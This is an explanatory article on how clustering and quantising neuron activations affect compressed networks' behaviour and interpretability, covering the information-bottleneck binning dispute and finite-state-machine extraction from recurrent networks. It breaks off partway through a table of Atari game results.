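# What clustering and quantising neurons discards, and what compression costs interpretability

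## What clustering and quantising do to a network's activations

A neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a passage of text, into an output, such as a label or a guess at the next word, through a long series of simple arithmetic steps. Programmers don't write those steps by hand. Instead, training adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the outputs are right, so people don't fully understand how the finished network works. Interpretability is the field of research that tries to find out. Engineers compress networks to make them fit on a phone or cost less to run, and this changes the numbers that interpretability researchers study.

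Much of compression consists of clustering and quantisation. Clustering groups similar things and replaces each group with one representative. Quantisation replaces a number, or a list of numbers, with the nearest member of a small fixed set. Both discard information, and the loss can harm the network's behaviour, a person's ability to explain that behaviour, both, or neither.

### Units, layers and weights

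The smallest working part of a network is the unit, or neuron. It takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant called the bias, and passes the total through a fixed curve, the activation function. The number that comes out is the unit's activation. In a slightly simplified form of the notation of Kuniya and Ohkubo (2026), in *Neuron merging via inverse-activation regression for post-training compression of sigmoid neural networks*, unit j computes

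zⱼ = φ(Σᵢ Wᵢⱼ xᵢ + bⱼ)

where the xᵢ are the incoming numbers, the Wᵢⱼ the weights, bⱼ the bias and φ the activation function.

Units are arranged in layers, and each layer feeds the next. Kuniya and Ohkubo's test network reads handwritten digits. It takes 784 pixel values as input, passes them through three layers of 1,024 units, and produces ten outputs, one per digit. For a given image, the 1,024 activations of a layer form its activation vector. A unit's outgoing weights are the numbers by which the next layer multiplies its activation, and they determine how much the unit affects later layers. After training, the weights are fixed and only the activations change with the input.

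### Four operations

Clustering and quantising operations are easiest to tell apart by what they do to a spreadsheet of one layer's activations for a thousand images, with a row for each image and a column for each unit. Grouping units merges columns, while grouping activation vectors merges rows. Rounding activations makes the number in every cell less precise. Rounding weights changes the network that computes the activations, rather than directly changing the recorded values.

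Grouping units makes the layer narrower. Kuniya and Ohkubo describe each unit by a list of numbers, either its weights and bias or its activations on a sample of inputs, and group the lists using k-means, a standard clustering algorithm. One representative unit then replaces each cluster. In one of their methods, its outgoing weights are the sum of the members' outgoing weights. This keeps the cluster's combined effect on the next layer but discards the differences between the members' responses, so the error grows as those responses diverge.

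Grouping activation vectors keeps every unit but replaces many similar states of the whole layer, each produced by one input, with a single representative state. This preserves which cluster a state belongs to but discards its position within the cluster. For example, it might preserve that a digit was a 7 but not how it slanted. Activations also tend to cluster during ordinary training. In *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2019) added a little random noise to every hidden unit and found that, as training went on, the activation vectors of inputs from the same class tended to draw together and became harder to tell apart.

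Quantising activations rounds each one to an allowed level while the network runs, leaving all units and connections in place. Sathyanarayanan and Xu (2026), in *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove*, split the resulting error into three parts. Values smaller than half the step between levels fall in what they call the deadzone and become zero. Clipping lowers values above the highest level to that level. All other values shift slightly to the nearest level. In their default scheme, the largest activation sets the step size for all the others, so the step size depends on the input.

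Weights are rounded once, before any input arrives, so the same distortion applies to every input. Duan (2026), in *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, spaces the rounding levels separately for each output of a layer, according to the largest weight feeding it. Small differences between weights disappear, and any weight with a magnitude below half a step becomes zero. The activations can still take values as finely spaced as before. Two inputs that used to produce different activations will nearly always still do so, but a slightly different network now produces them.

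### The uniform quantiser

Most rounding in practice uses evenly spaced levels. The rule is

q(x) = s · round(x / s)

where s, the step, is the gap between neighbouring levels. With n levels spread over a range R, the step is R/(n − 1), as Helcig, Kurtić and Alistarh (2026), in *Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models*, set it out. The error never exceeds s/2, and *Oscillations Make Neural Networks Robust to Quantization* (2025) locates that worst case at the thresholds, the points midway between two levels.

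With five evenly spaced levels from 0 to 1, the step is 0.25 and the largest possible error is 0.125. Five example activations are quantised as follows.

| Activation | Divided by step | Rounded | New value | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.00 | −0.10 |
| 0.30 | 1.2 | 1 | 0.25 | −0.05 |
| 0.35 | 1.4 | 1 | 0.25 | −0.10 |
| 0.60 | 2.4 | 2 | 0.50 | −0.10 |
| 0.95 | 3.8 | 4 | 1.00 | +0.05 |

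The weakest activation has gone to zero, and 0.30 and 0.35 have become the same number.

*Adaptive Quantization for Deep Neural Network* (2017) treats the error as equally likely to fall anywhere between −s/2 and +s/2, where s is the step. The average error is then zero, and its variance, the average squared error, is the integral of e²/s over that interval, or s²/12. With a step of 0.25, that is about 0.0052. The squared errors in the table average 0.0070, about as close as can be expected from five numbers. One extra bit of storage roughly doubles the number of levels, which halves the step and cuts the variance to a quarter.

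The s²/12 rule is an approximation that requires values spread across many levels. If most values fall in the deadzone, those values round to zero, so the error on each is as large as the value itself and no longer behaves like random noise. Sathyanarayanan and Xu tested this by rounding a single layer's activations in language models and, separately, adding random noise of the same size. Rounding harmed the models' ability to use information from earlier in their input far more than the noise did.

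### Why a merged distinction stays merged

Suppose the 0.30 in the table came from a photo of a wolf and the 0.35 from a photo of a husky, and that the layer has no other unit. After rounding, every later layer receives 0.25 in both cases, so the network produces the same output for both photos. That output can favour whichever animal was more common in training, but it cannot depend on which of the two photos the network was given.

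Mutual information puts a number on this. It measures how much the uncertainty about one thing shrinks when somebody observes another:

I(X; T) = H(X) − H(X | T)

Here X is the input, T is the layer's activation vector, H(X) is the uncertainty about the input before seeing T, in bits, and H(X | T) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. With four equally likely inputs, H(X) is 2 bits. If each input produces its own activation vector, H(X | T) is zero and the mutual information I(X; T) is the full 2 bits. Merging two of the four vectors leaves one bit of uncertainty half the time, so H(X | T) rises to half a bit and the mutual information falls to 1.5 bits. For any later processing g, the data processing inequality gives I(X; g(T)) ≤ I(X; T), so extra layers can't raise the mutual information above 1.5 bits.

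The inequality applies only to processing that gets all its information about the input from T. In many networks, information can also bypass T. In a transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, each component adds its output to a shared running total called the residual stream, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Understanding AI from the Inside*. If rounding one component's input erases a distinction, the stream may still carry that distinction to later components.

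Mutual information also doesn't depend on what the information is about. A bit about the animal in an image counts the same as a bit about the grass behind it, regardless of whether the network uses either bit or a person could read it off.

### Losing behaviour and losing explanations

Behavioural loss is the change that compression causes in a network's outputs or accuracy, and its apparent size depends on how strict the test is. Helcig and colleagues use two standards for language models. Compression is "task-lossless" if scores on standard tests stay within the variation caused by random sampling of words, and "distribution-lossless" if the probabilities for the next word barely change. To measure the second, stricter standard, they take the smaller of the probabilities that the original and compressed models give each candidate word, then add these up. If the original gives two words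 0.7 and 0.3 and the compressed model gives them 0.6 and 0.4, the overlap is 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.9, even though both models prefer the same word. Their method met the task standard with as few as 3.3 bits per weight but needed 5 to 6 for an average overlap of 0.99.

Explanatory loss is different. It covers the distinctions that a person could read in the original network and can no longer read after compression.

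Merging units can leave a network's output unchanged while discarding information from its activations. For example, one unit might respond to cats and another to dogs, with the next layer adding them to get an "animal" score. A cat photo gives activations of 0.9 and 0, a dog photo gives 0 and 0.9, and the score is 0.9 for both. Replacing the two units with one that carries their sum leaves the output identical on every photo, so the behavioural loss is zero, but someone inspecting the layer can no longer tell which animal was in the photo. The merger preserves the output only because the next layer gives both units the same weight. If a later unit computed cat minus dog, the merger would change that unit's output.

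Losing this distinction doesn't affect the animal score, because the original network also discards it one layer later. But someone asking whether the network can recognise a dog, or hoping to retrain its last layer to name the species, would get different answers from the two versions.

The reverse also happens. If both outgoing weights are 0.6 and quantising rounds them to 0.5, the animal score falls by a sixth on every photo, but the cat unit still detects cats as well as before.

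A network can become harder to interpret unit by unit without losing any information. In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) replaced 256 units in one layer of AlexNet, an early image classifier, with 256 random mixtures of those units. This was a rotation that the next layer can undo exactly, leaving the network's outputs and mutual information unchanged, but the number of distinct visual concepts matched by individual units fell by 80%. When they retrained the upper layers on top of a scrambled layer, accuracy reached 51.7%, compared with 51.9% without the scrambling.

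Ordinary weight rounding produces a milder version of this effect. In *Same Predictions, Different Reasons*, Rabbi, Farabe and Rahman (2026) rounded the weights of five image classifiers to 8 and 4 bits, and accuracy dropped only marginally. They compared explanation maps from before and after rounding using LIME, a method that perturbs an image many times to estimate which regions drive the prediction. For DenseNet161, the new maps' correlation with the originals was 0.99 at 8 bits and 0.98 at 4 bits. For EfficientNet-B0, it was 0.23 and 0.11. LIME's perturbations are random, which could account for some of the disagreement, though DenseNet161's near-perfect match suggests the method can give consistent results. The new maps still picked out regions that mattered to the rounded network's predictions, so the compressed EfficientNet-B0 could still be explained, but the original maps would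 be misleading.

### Features, superposition and circuits

The cat unit is a simplified example. Real units often respond strongly to several unrelated things. The usual explanation, called superposition, is that a network represents more features than it has units, so each unit helps represent several. A feature here is a property of the input that the network represents, often as a direction across many units.

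Two units can hold three features this way. Feature A pushes the pair of activations towards (1, 0), B towards (−0.5, 0.87) and C towards (−0.5, −0.87). As long as only one feature is present at a time, it can be identified from the pair of numbers, but neither unit is dedicated to a single feature. Suppose the five-level grid is extended below zero with the same step of 0.25, and each feature appears at a strength of only 0.14. A gives (0.14, 0), which rounds to (0.25, 0). B gives (−0.07, 0.12) and C gives (−0.07, −0.12), which both round to (0, 0). All three features were equally strong, but rounding erases B and C because their activation is spread across both units.

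To read features in superposition, researchers train a second network, a sparse autoencoder (SAE), which rewrites an activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. For Gemma-2-2B, a small Google language model, Duan uses an SAE with 16,384 directions for a vector of 2,304 numbers. To describe computation rather than activations, researchers use circuits. A circuit is a subset of a network's parts and connections that is enough to produce one behaviour.

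### How researchers measure interpretability

Explanatory loss needs a yardstick, and there are several in use, none of them very good.

Zhou and colleagues matched units to concepts using images labelled for 1,197 visual concepts. They marked the regions where a unit was most active, then divided the area those regions shared with a concept's label by the total area covered by either. A unit counts as a detector for a concept if this ratio is above 0.04. A unit that tracks something outside the list scores badly, even if its role is clear.

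Precision is the proportion of a unit's most strongly activating images that belong to one class. It doesn't account for images of that class that the unit misses. In *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) found an AlexNet unit with a precision of 0.98 for monarch butterflies, based on its top 60 images. Those 60 included only 59 of the 1,241 monarchs in the data, and 72 monarchs did not activate the unit at all.

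Circuit size counts the parts needed for a behaviour, on the reasoning that a smaller mechanism is easier to follow. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) reports circuits about 16 times smaller in networks trained to keep most weights at zero than in ordinary networks of comparable quality. But *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) points out that a circuit covers only what its weights do for one task, and the same weights may do something else on another task.

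Feature survival is the measure designed for compression. Duan runs the same text through the original and compressed models, applies the same sparse autoencoder (SAE) to both models' activations, and counts a feature as surviving if its activations in the two models have a correlation above 0.9. The result depends on which features the SAE learned, and SAEs trained on identical data from different random initialisations learn substantially different features.

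## Measuring lost information by sorting activations into bins

Researchers also use rounding to measure how much information a network discards as it learns. They record its activations, sort them into bins and count how many fall in each, while the network itself runs at full precision. In the best-known attempt, *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017) concluded that networks spend most of their training discarding details of their inputs. Critics replied that the binning itself produced much of this apparent loss.

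### The information bottleneck

The theory behind the experiment, the information bottleneck, describes an ideal summary. Given an input X with a label Y, a good summary T holds as much information as possible about Y and as little as possible about X. In symbols, it minimises

I(X; T) − β I(T; Y)

where I is mutual information and β sets how much a bit about the label is worth compared with a bit about the input. If T is a layer's activation vector and the inputs are handwritten digits, the ideal layer keeps the identity of the digit and drops its slant.

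Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby tested this on a small network with layers of 12, 10, 7, 5, 4, 3 and 2 units. The network sorted 4,096 possible inputs, each made of 12 on-or-off values, into two classes. Its units used tanh, an S-shaped activation function that flattens out at −1 and 1. They divided that range into 30 equal bins, replaced every activation with its bin, and calculated each layer's mutual information with the input and with the label. They repeated this throughout training for 50 networks with different random starting weights.

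For the first few hundred epochs, or passes through the training data, the layers gained information about the label. Over the next thousands of epochs, they lost information about the input. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby called these phases fitting and compression. They attributed compression to the randomness of stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method, which adjusts the weights using small random batches of examples. They also believed compression was largely why networks generalise, meaning they do well on inputs they weren't trained on.

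The paper also warns that attempts to interpret single neurons "can be meaningless", because the final weights looked random, which suggested that a huge number of different networks would do the job equally well. But it can still be possible to explain how one network solves a task, even if many others solve it too. Mutual information can't show whether single neurons are interpretable either, since rotating AlexNet's units left it unchanged while making single units much harder to interpret.

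### Why the true value never moves

Without the bins, the mutual information between the input and every layer would have been log₂ 4,096 = 12 bits before, during and after training, so there would have been no change to plot. A trained network is deterministic, so the same input always produces the same activations. Tanh never gives the same output for two different totals, and with real-valued weights the chance that two of the 4,096 inputs produce exactly the same activations is zero. Anyone who knew a layer's activations to unlimited precision could therefore work out the input. If the inputs vary continuously, no finite number of bits can identify one exactly, and the mutual information is infinite.

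Binning makes the mutual information finite and lets it change, but its measured value then depends on the bin width. For example, consider a single unit that computes tanh(wx), where w is its weight, with four equally likely inputs: −2, −0.5, 0.5 and 2. The true mutual information is 2 bits for any nonzero weight. This example compares four bins of width 0.5 with 40 bins of width 0.05 as training increases the weight from 0.2 to 3.

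| Weight | Activations | Bits with width 0.5 | Bits with width 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −0.380, −0.100, 0.100, 0.380 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.5 | −0.762, −0.245, 0.245, 0.762 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | −0.99999, −0.905, 0.905, 0.99999 | 1 | 2 |

With the wide bins, the information rises and then falls, like fitting followed by compression, while with the narrow bins it stays at 2 bits over the same range of weights. The activations are at first so small that they all land in the two middle wide bins. By the end, they have moved to the flat ends of the tanh curve and land in the two outer ones. With the narrow bins, the information falls at larger weights. At a weight of 4, the activation for an input of 0.5 reaches 0.964 and shares the top narrow bin with the activation for an input of 2.

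Goldfeld and colleagues recalculated the curves for Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby's network with several bin sizes. As the bins shrank, the curves converged on the constant 12 bits.

### Changing the activation function

If compression comes from activations piling up at the ends of the tanh curve, a different curve should remove it. In *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning* (2018), Saxe, Bansal and colleagues reproduced the original result, then switched to ReLU, a common activation function that turns negative totals into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Because ReLU has no upper limit, they spread 100 bins between the smallest and largest activations seen in training. Information about the input rose throughout training in every ReLU layer.

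They then went back to tanh and changed only the bins. They spaced the bin edges evenly along the unit's total input, before tanh squashes it, which puts many more bins near −1 and 1. With these bins, compression disappeared from most layers. With bins as fine as the computer's number format, most layers stayed at 12 bits. Only the smallest layers nearest the output compressed, near the very end of training, when tanh's outputs were too close together for the format to distinguish.

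Saxe and colleagues also tested whether the randomness of small batches causes compression, and whether compression causes generalisation. Training on the whole dataset at once, which removes that randomness, produced about the same compression. Tanh networks trained on only 30% of the data compressed but still overfitted, meaning they did better on the training examples than on new ones. ReLU networks generalised without compressing.

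The argument began before the critique was published. According to Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen (2021) in *Information Bottleneck*, the original authors replied on OpenReview, a public peer-review site, that their critics "don't know how to estimate mutual information correctly", and presented a ReLU network that did show two phases. Saxe's team tried two more estimation methods and still found no compression with ReLU. Both sides had a point about estimation, because the network itself did not fix the quantity that either side was measuring.

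One of the critics' examples halves the incoming weight of a unit with no activation function and doubles its outgoing weight. The network still computes exactly the same outputs, but the unit's activations now cover half the range and fall into about half as many bins, so the measured information drops by about a bit.

A network's total information about its input can also hide the forgetting that the theory describes. Saxe and colleagues trained a network on 100 inputs, of which only 30 affected the correct answer. Its total information about the input didn't fall, but its information about the 70 irrelevant inputs rose at first and then fell. This fall happened while the network was learning to use the other 30, rather than in a separate phase afterwards.

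### Building the noise into the network

Goldfeld and colleagues wanted a version of the quantity that described the network rather than the bins. That was the purpose of the noise in their hidden units, which they added both during training and afterwards:

T = f(previous layer) + Z

Here f is the layer's ordinary computation and Z is fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation β (unrelated to the β above). Later layers receive the noisy values. If two inputs produce activations much closer together than β, the rest of the network can't reliably tell them apart, so the information distinguishing them really is lost.

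The smallest example is a single tanh unit with four possible inputs and a noise level of β = 0.01. The unit must learn to separate 3 from −3, −1 and 1. Its weight starts at zero, so all four activations coincide and carry no information. As the weight grows, the activations spread out until the noise is too small to blur them together, which gives 2 bits. Then the activations for the three inputs in the same class approach the lower limit of the tanh curve. First −3 and −1 merge, leaving three distinguishable groups and 1.5 bits. Later 1 joins them, leaving two groups and 0.81 bits. The mutual information falls at each merger, around epochs 1,000 and 10,000. With much larger noise, the three inputs are never distinguishable, so the information only rises as the two classes separate.

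The same thing happened in a noisy version of Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby's network. Information fell when activation vectors from the same class drew together, and the binned measure rose and fell with it. When the researchers added a penalty that kept the weights from growing large, the clusters and the compression disappeared, and test accuracy was 98%, compared with 97% without the penalty. So the original experiment had measured something real, namely how tightly the activation vectors cluster at the scale of a bin, but clustering doesn't require any loss of information.

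When layers are wide, binning each unit stops working even as a measure of clustering. Goldfeld and colleagues trained a larger network on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. With only two bins per unit, nearly all of 10,000 images had their own combination of bins. The binned information stayed close to its maximum throughout training, although the distances between activation vectors showed clear clustering by digit in the later layers.

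### Networks that really are quantised

Lorenzen and colleagues instead made the bins part of the network by training it with activations rounded to 8 bits, or 256 levels, so that each layer received only the rounded values. On the original task, they could then run all 4,096 inputs and count the distinct activation vectors exactly.

Each side of the dispute was partly right. In tanh networks, the last hidden layer compressed, but the earlier ones kept nearly all their information. In ReLU networks, no hidden layer compressed. The output layer compressed in both. The quantised networks were about as accurate as unquantised ones, so 8 bits was enough for the task.

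Rounding to 4 bits gave information curves closer to those from coarse binning, but the networks fitted the data less well. This suggests that the network needs some of the differences between activations that coarse bins ignore. Someone who bins a full-precision network that coarsely would count those differences as lost while the network is still using them.

On MNIST, ReLU layers showed a little compression when the network included a two-unit layer, which limited accuracy to about 90%. Wider networks exceeded 95% accuracy, but their measured information stayed at its maximum in nearly every layer.

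Nothnagel and Geiger (2026), in *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks*, doubt the MNIST figures. A layer of eight 8-bit units has 2⁶⁴ possible states, and they estimate that a reliable measurement would take about 10³⁵ images. With far fewer, nearly every image produces a different state, so the information estimate is close to the logarithm of the number of images regardless of the true value. The objection is weaker for the original task, where the 4,096 inputs are the whole population rather than a sample.

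### The dispute in 2025 and 2026

Some recent papers still support the two-phase account. *A Two-Phase Perspective on Deep Learning Dynamics* (2025) treats the two phases as the typical course of training. *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* (2025) redefines the measured quantity using synergy, the extra predictive power of inputs considered together, and finds compression with five activation functions.

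Nothnagel and Geiger used only layers small enough to measure and gave each unit only two possible activations. Most of their 375 networks lost information after reaching a peak, often a quarter or more of it. But compression wasn't reliably correlated with accuracy. Networks that kept less information were more accurate in one design trained on MNIST (a rank correlation of −0.76) but less accurate in another trained on pictures of clothing (0.86).

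In one of the MNIST networks, which was 96.8% accurate, the last hidden layer held little more than log₂ 10 (about 3.3) bits. This suggests that its ten on-or-off units had settled into about ten patterns, one for each digit. Someone inspecting that layer could probably tell which digit was written, but very little about how.

Adilova, Petzka and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric and Information Compression of Representations in Deep Learning*, compared about 500 trained networks with built-in noise. Networks with tighter class clusters tended to hold more information about the input, the opposite of what Goldfeld's results would suggest. In two sets of runs with an image classifier, tighter clusters went with less information. The likely reason is that low information can come from tight clusters or from heavy noise. Goldfeld and colleagues held the noise fixed and followed one network through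 training, so only the clusters could change. In half of Adilova's experiments, the networks learned how much noise to add, so the resolution of the measurement varied between networks.

*Learning is Forgetting* (Conklin, Hosking and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent study, and it covers language models. It found an expansion followed by a slow compression in the 7- and 32-billion-parameter versions of OLMo2, an open language model, but the 1-billion version never compressed much. Binning each unit would have taken too much memory, so the study grouped whole activation vectors. Its method scales every vector to the same length and assigns it, in fractions, to 100 random directions according to how closely it points towards each. This discards the vector's length and can register at most log₂ 100, or 6.6 bits, for a vector of thousands of numbers, so measured compression doesn't show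 that the finer details have gone. The paper claims only to compare models on the same text, not to measure their true information. The measure has some value for such comparisons, because across 47 models, those with more information about the following text per bit about the preceding text tended to score better on standard tests, with a correlation of 0.52.

### Choosing a resolution

Whether merging two activations counts as a loss depends on how later units use them. In the worked example, the wide bins merge 0.905 and 0.99999. A later unit with an incoming weight of 100 and a bias of −95 would turn these into totals of −4.5 and about 5, and could respond in opposite ways. With a weight of 1, the totals would differ by less than 0.1, which might never affect the output.

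Experiments can show how precise activations need to be for a task. Goldfeld and colleagues trained MNIST networks with different amounts of noise and counted their mistakes on the same validation images. The networks averaged 50 mistakes without noise, 51 at a noise level of 0.1, 86 at 0.2 and 2,200 at 0.5. Recognising digits in those networks evidently doesn't depend on activation differences much smaller than 0.1.

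A person trying to explain the network may need a different resolution from the classifier. Someone who only wants to know whether a unit is on or off can use two bins, while someone studying how it responds to slant may need to keep differences that the classifier doesn't use. A figure for bits lost is meaningful only with a stated resolution and a reason why that resolution matters to the later layers or to the person explaining the network.

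## Turning recurrent networks into finite state machines

A recurrent network reads a sequence one symbol at a time and carries an activation vector, the hidden state, from each step to the next. Two hidden states can safely share a cluster if they would lead to the same outputs whatever symbols came next, because merging them doesn't change the network's behaviour. If only a few groups remain after all such mergers, a small, readable table can replace the whole network. Researchers have been extracting such tables since the early 1990s, usually by clustering or quantising hidden states.

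### Networks and machines with memory

In symbols, a recurrent network computes

hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, xₜ) and yₜ = g(hₜ)

where xₜ is the symbol at step t, hₜ the hidden state and yₜ the output. The functions f and g stay the same at every step, so the hidden state is the network's only memory of earlier symbols.

A finite state machine works the same way but has a fixed list of states. A table gives the next state for each combination of current state and symbol. This machine accepts strings of 0s and 1s that never contain three 0s in a row:

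| State | What has happened | Next state on 0 | Next state on 1 | Verdict if the string ends here |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (start) | The last symbol wasn't 0 | B | A | Accept |
| B | One 0 in a row | C | A | Accept |
| C | Two 0s in a row | D | A | Accept |
| D | Three 0s in a row at some point | D | D | Reject |

The string 0100 takes the machine from A to B, back to A, then to B and C, so the machine accepts the string. Another 0 would take the machine to D, which it can never leave. This rule is the fourth of the Tomita grammars, seven simple rules for strings of 0s and 1s that are a standard test in this field.

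The strings 0 and 10 can both lead to B because adding the same symbols to each always gives the same verdict. The strings 0 and 00 need separate states because adding another 0 gives 00, which is acceptable, and 000, which is not. *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines* (Marzouk, 2020) sets out the general rule, called Nerode equivalence. Two strings w and v can share a state exactly when, for every continuation z, the correct verdict on wz is the same as on vz. The smallest possible machine has one state for each group of equivalent strings. Checking brackets nested to any depth creates infinitely many groups, so no finite state machine can do it. But recurrent networks can learn some tasks of this kind, as Wiles, Blair and Bodén describe in *Representation Beyond Finite States*.

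### The extraction procedure

Most extraction methods follow five steps:

1. Run the trained network on many strings and record the hidden state after every symbol.
2. Divide the recorded vectors into groups. Each group becomes a state of the machine.
3. For each group and symbol, record which group the network moves to next.
4. Resolve conflicts, where vectors in one group move to different groups on the same symbol. The simplest rule keeps the most common move and ignores the rest.
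5. Minimise the machine by merging states that no continuation can tell apart. A standard algorithm does this without changing any verdict.

The choice of groups in the second step matters most. *Extracting and Learning an Unknown Grammar with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Giles, Miller and colleagues, 1992) divides each unit's range, from 0 to 1, into q equal parts. With q = 2, the hidden state (0.6, 0.4, 0.2) becomes (1, 0, 0). A network with n units has qⁿ possible cells, so ten units give 1,024 cells at q = 2 and more than a million at q = 4. Most cells stay empty, and the method creates a state only when the network reaches a new cell.

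They tested this on a randomly generated grammar that they hadn't looked at. They trained four small networks on 1,000 example strings, and three learned the examples. Extraction at several values of q produced many different machines, usually with more than 100 states, but two networks produced the same 10-state machine. They guessed correctly that this machine was the true grammar. The networks usually misclassified fewer than 1% of the 65,535 strings of up to 15 symbols, while the extracted machine classified them all correctly.

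The alternative is to run k-means on whole hidden states. The number of clusters then doesn't depend on the number of units, but someone has to choose it. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2017) tested how much this choice matters in *An Empirical Evaluation of Rule Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks*. For each Tomita grammar, they trained ten networks with different random initial hidden states, then extracted a machine from each using every number of clusters from 3 to 15. On average, 75% of the 130 machines extracted per grammar were perfectly accurate, ranging from 50% for the third grammar to 100% for the first.

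Some of the failures were inevitable. The training strings all had at least three symbols, and the machines learned to reject shorter ones, which took extra states. The third grammar needed six states, so runs with three, four or five clusters could not succeed. With more clusters, accuracy was much higher and varied little between networks.

Extracted machines can also be more accurate than the networks they came from. In one of Wang's experiments, a network trained on the fourth grammar classified every short test string correctly but fewer than 1% of strings with 200 symbols. Almost every random string that long contains three 0s in a row, so the network must have been wrongly accepting nearly all of them. The machine extracted from it classified all the long strings correctly. This makes the machine a better guide to the grammar, but a poor description of how the network treats long strings,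 since the two disagree on more than 99% of them.

### Too few states, too many states, or the wrong machine

Clusters that are too coarse merge histories that the task requires the network to keep apart. Suppose k-means puts states B and C of the example machine in one cluster. When another 0 arrives, the B vectors stay in the merged cluster and the C vectors move to D. In long random strings the first transition happens twice as often as the second, so the majority rule keeps it and deletes the only path to D. The resulting machine accepts every string, including 000. Minimising can't repair this, because the clustering has already removed the distinction between B and C.

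If the groups are too fine, minimising can merge the duplicates, but only once the table is complete. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, tried the equal-parts method with q = 2 on networks whose hidden states had at least 50 numbers, which allows at least 2⁵⁰ cells, about a quadrillion. After 1,000 seconds the tables were still incomplete, and many had more than 60,000 states. They covered almost none of the 1,000-symbol test strings. They were often more than 99% accurate on the strings they covered, but perhaps only because nearly every hidden state had a cell to itself. The binned MNIST networks had the same problem.

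Kolen (1994), in *Fool's Gold*, made the deeper objection that the network may not be a finite state machine at any resolution. He built a network of three tanh units that takes no input and outputs A or B depending on the sign of its first unit. He started it from 1,000 points within 0.01 of one another. By the seventh step some points gave A and others B, and by the fiftieth they had spread across the network's whole range. Starting the points closer together only delays the divergence. By definition, points grouped into one state should all have the same future, and here they don't. An extraction method would record the divergence as random moves between states, although the network is deterministic.

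Kolen also argued that the choice of groups can determine what kind of machine a researcher finds. In one example, a white dot sits on a spinning wheel, and an observer notes at regular intervals whether it is on the right (r) or the left (l). Each turn gives a run of r's followed by a run of l's, and the lengths of the two runs differ by at most one. A machine that handles wheels of every speed must keep count of the r's, which no finite state machine can do for runs of unlimited length. If the observer divides the same wheel into three regions instead, the sequences require a still more powerful type of machine.

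Wang and colleagues answer the first objection by training networks from ten random starts per grammar. The choice of start made little difference once there were enough clusters, which shows that training reliably produces hidden states that cluster well on these tasks. But each start produced a new network, whereas Kolen's argument concerns nearby states inside one trained network. Mike Casey's 1996 proof, cited in *Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers* (Ginn, Palmer and Hulden, 2026), is a better answer. It shows that a network that robustly learns a finite-state task must organise its hidden states to match the corresponding machine. The objection is therefore strongest when the network has learned the task imperfectly, or when nobody knows whether the task is finite-state.

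*Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks* (Marzouk and de la Higuera, 2020) compares recurrent language models that use ReLU units with finite state machines that assign a number to each string. It proves that no algorithm can always decide whether such a model and such a machine agree on every string. The proof allows hidden values of unlimited precision. Real computers have limited precision, so a real network has finitely many states, but still far too many to check one by one.

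### Splitting groups only when necessary

Weiss and colleagues do not choose the groups in advance. They use L*, an algorithm that learns a finite state machine from a teacher's answers to two kinds of query. The first is whether a particular string is acceptable, and the network's output gives the answer directly. The second is whether a proposed machine is correct, and if it isn't, the teacher must supply a string that the machine gets wrong.

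To answer the second kind, they keep a separate, very coarse grouping of the network's hidden states, build a second machine from it, and search for disagreements between the two machines. Suppose L* has proposed the correct four-state machine, but the grouping puts the hidden states after 0 and after 00 together. The proposed machine predicts that one more 0 will separate them, so the method runs 00 and 000 through the network. If the network accepts 00 and rejects 000, the group was too coarse, and the method splits it in two. If the network's answer contradicts the proposed machine, L* gets a counterexample and revises its proposal.

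An actual pair of strings justifies every split, and each split after the deliberately large first one adds one group. The method recovered all seven Tomita grammars in under two seconds each. In a harder test, it recovered exactly the right machine within 30 seconds for 36 of 54 networks trained on random grammars.

The method also found mistakes that ordinary testing had missed. Two networks trained to check for balanced brackets scored 100% on about 44,600 training strings. Each counterexample extended L*'s machine to brackets nested one level deeper, until the method found an unbalanced string that one of the networks accepted. Another network, trained to recognise simple email addresses, scored 100% on 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings, but within seconds the method found that it accepted strings with no @ sign, such as 5x.nem. For this network, k-means with up to 100 clusters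 produced a machine that rejected every string.

The method never produced a good machine for the email network either. After almost three minutes, it proposed one with 134 states that did little better than chance, then ran out of time. Weiss and colleagues suspect that no small machine could represent what the network had learned. Even so, the counterexamples revealed something useful about the network that its test scores had not.

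### Quantised bottlenecks in game-playing networks

A machine extracted by any of these methods is separate from the network and only approximates it. In *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018) instead put the quantisation inside the network. They worked with networks that play Atari games, taking in an image and outputting a move at each step.

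They first trained an autoencoder, a network that squeezes a vector through a narrow layer and then reconstructs it. Every unit in the narrow layer had to output −1, 0 or 1. Tanh makes 0 hard to reach because it is steepest there, so they used

φ(x) = 1.5 tanh(x) + 0.5 tanh(−3x)

which has a slope of zero at x = 0. They inserted one autoencoder where the network passes its hidden state to the next step and another where it passes on information from the image. Where this lowered the score, they trained the modified network further to match the original's probabilities for each move. Finally, they recorded all the quantised states and observations that occurred in play and minimised the resulting machine.

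The results below are for autoencoders with 64 units for the hidden state and 400 for the image.

| Game | Original score | Quantised score | States before and after minimising | Observations before and after minimising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 | 21 | 373 → 3 | 372 → 10 |
| Freeway | 21 | 21 | 1 → 1 | 1 → 1 |
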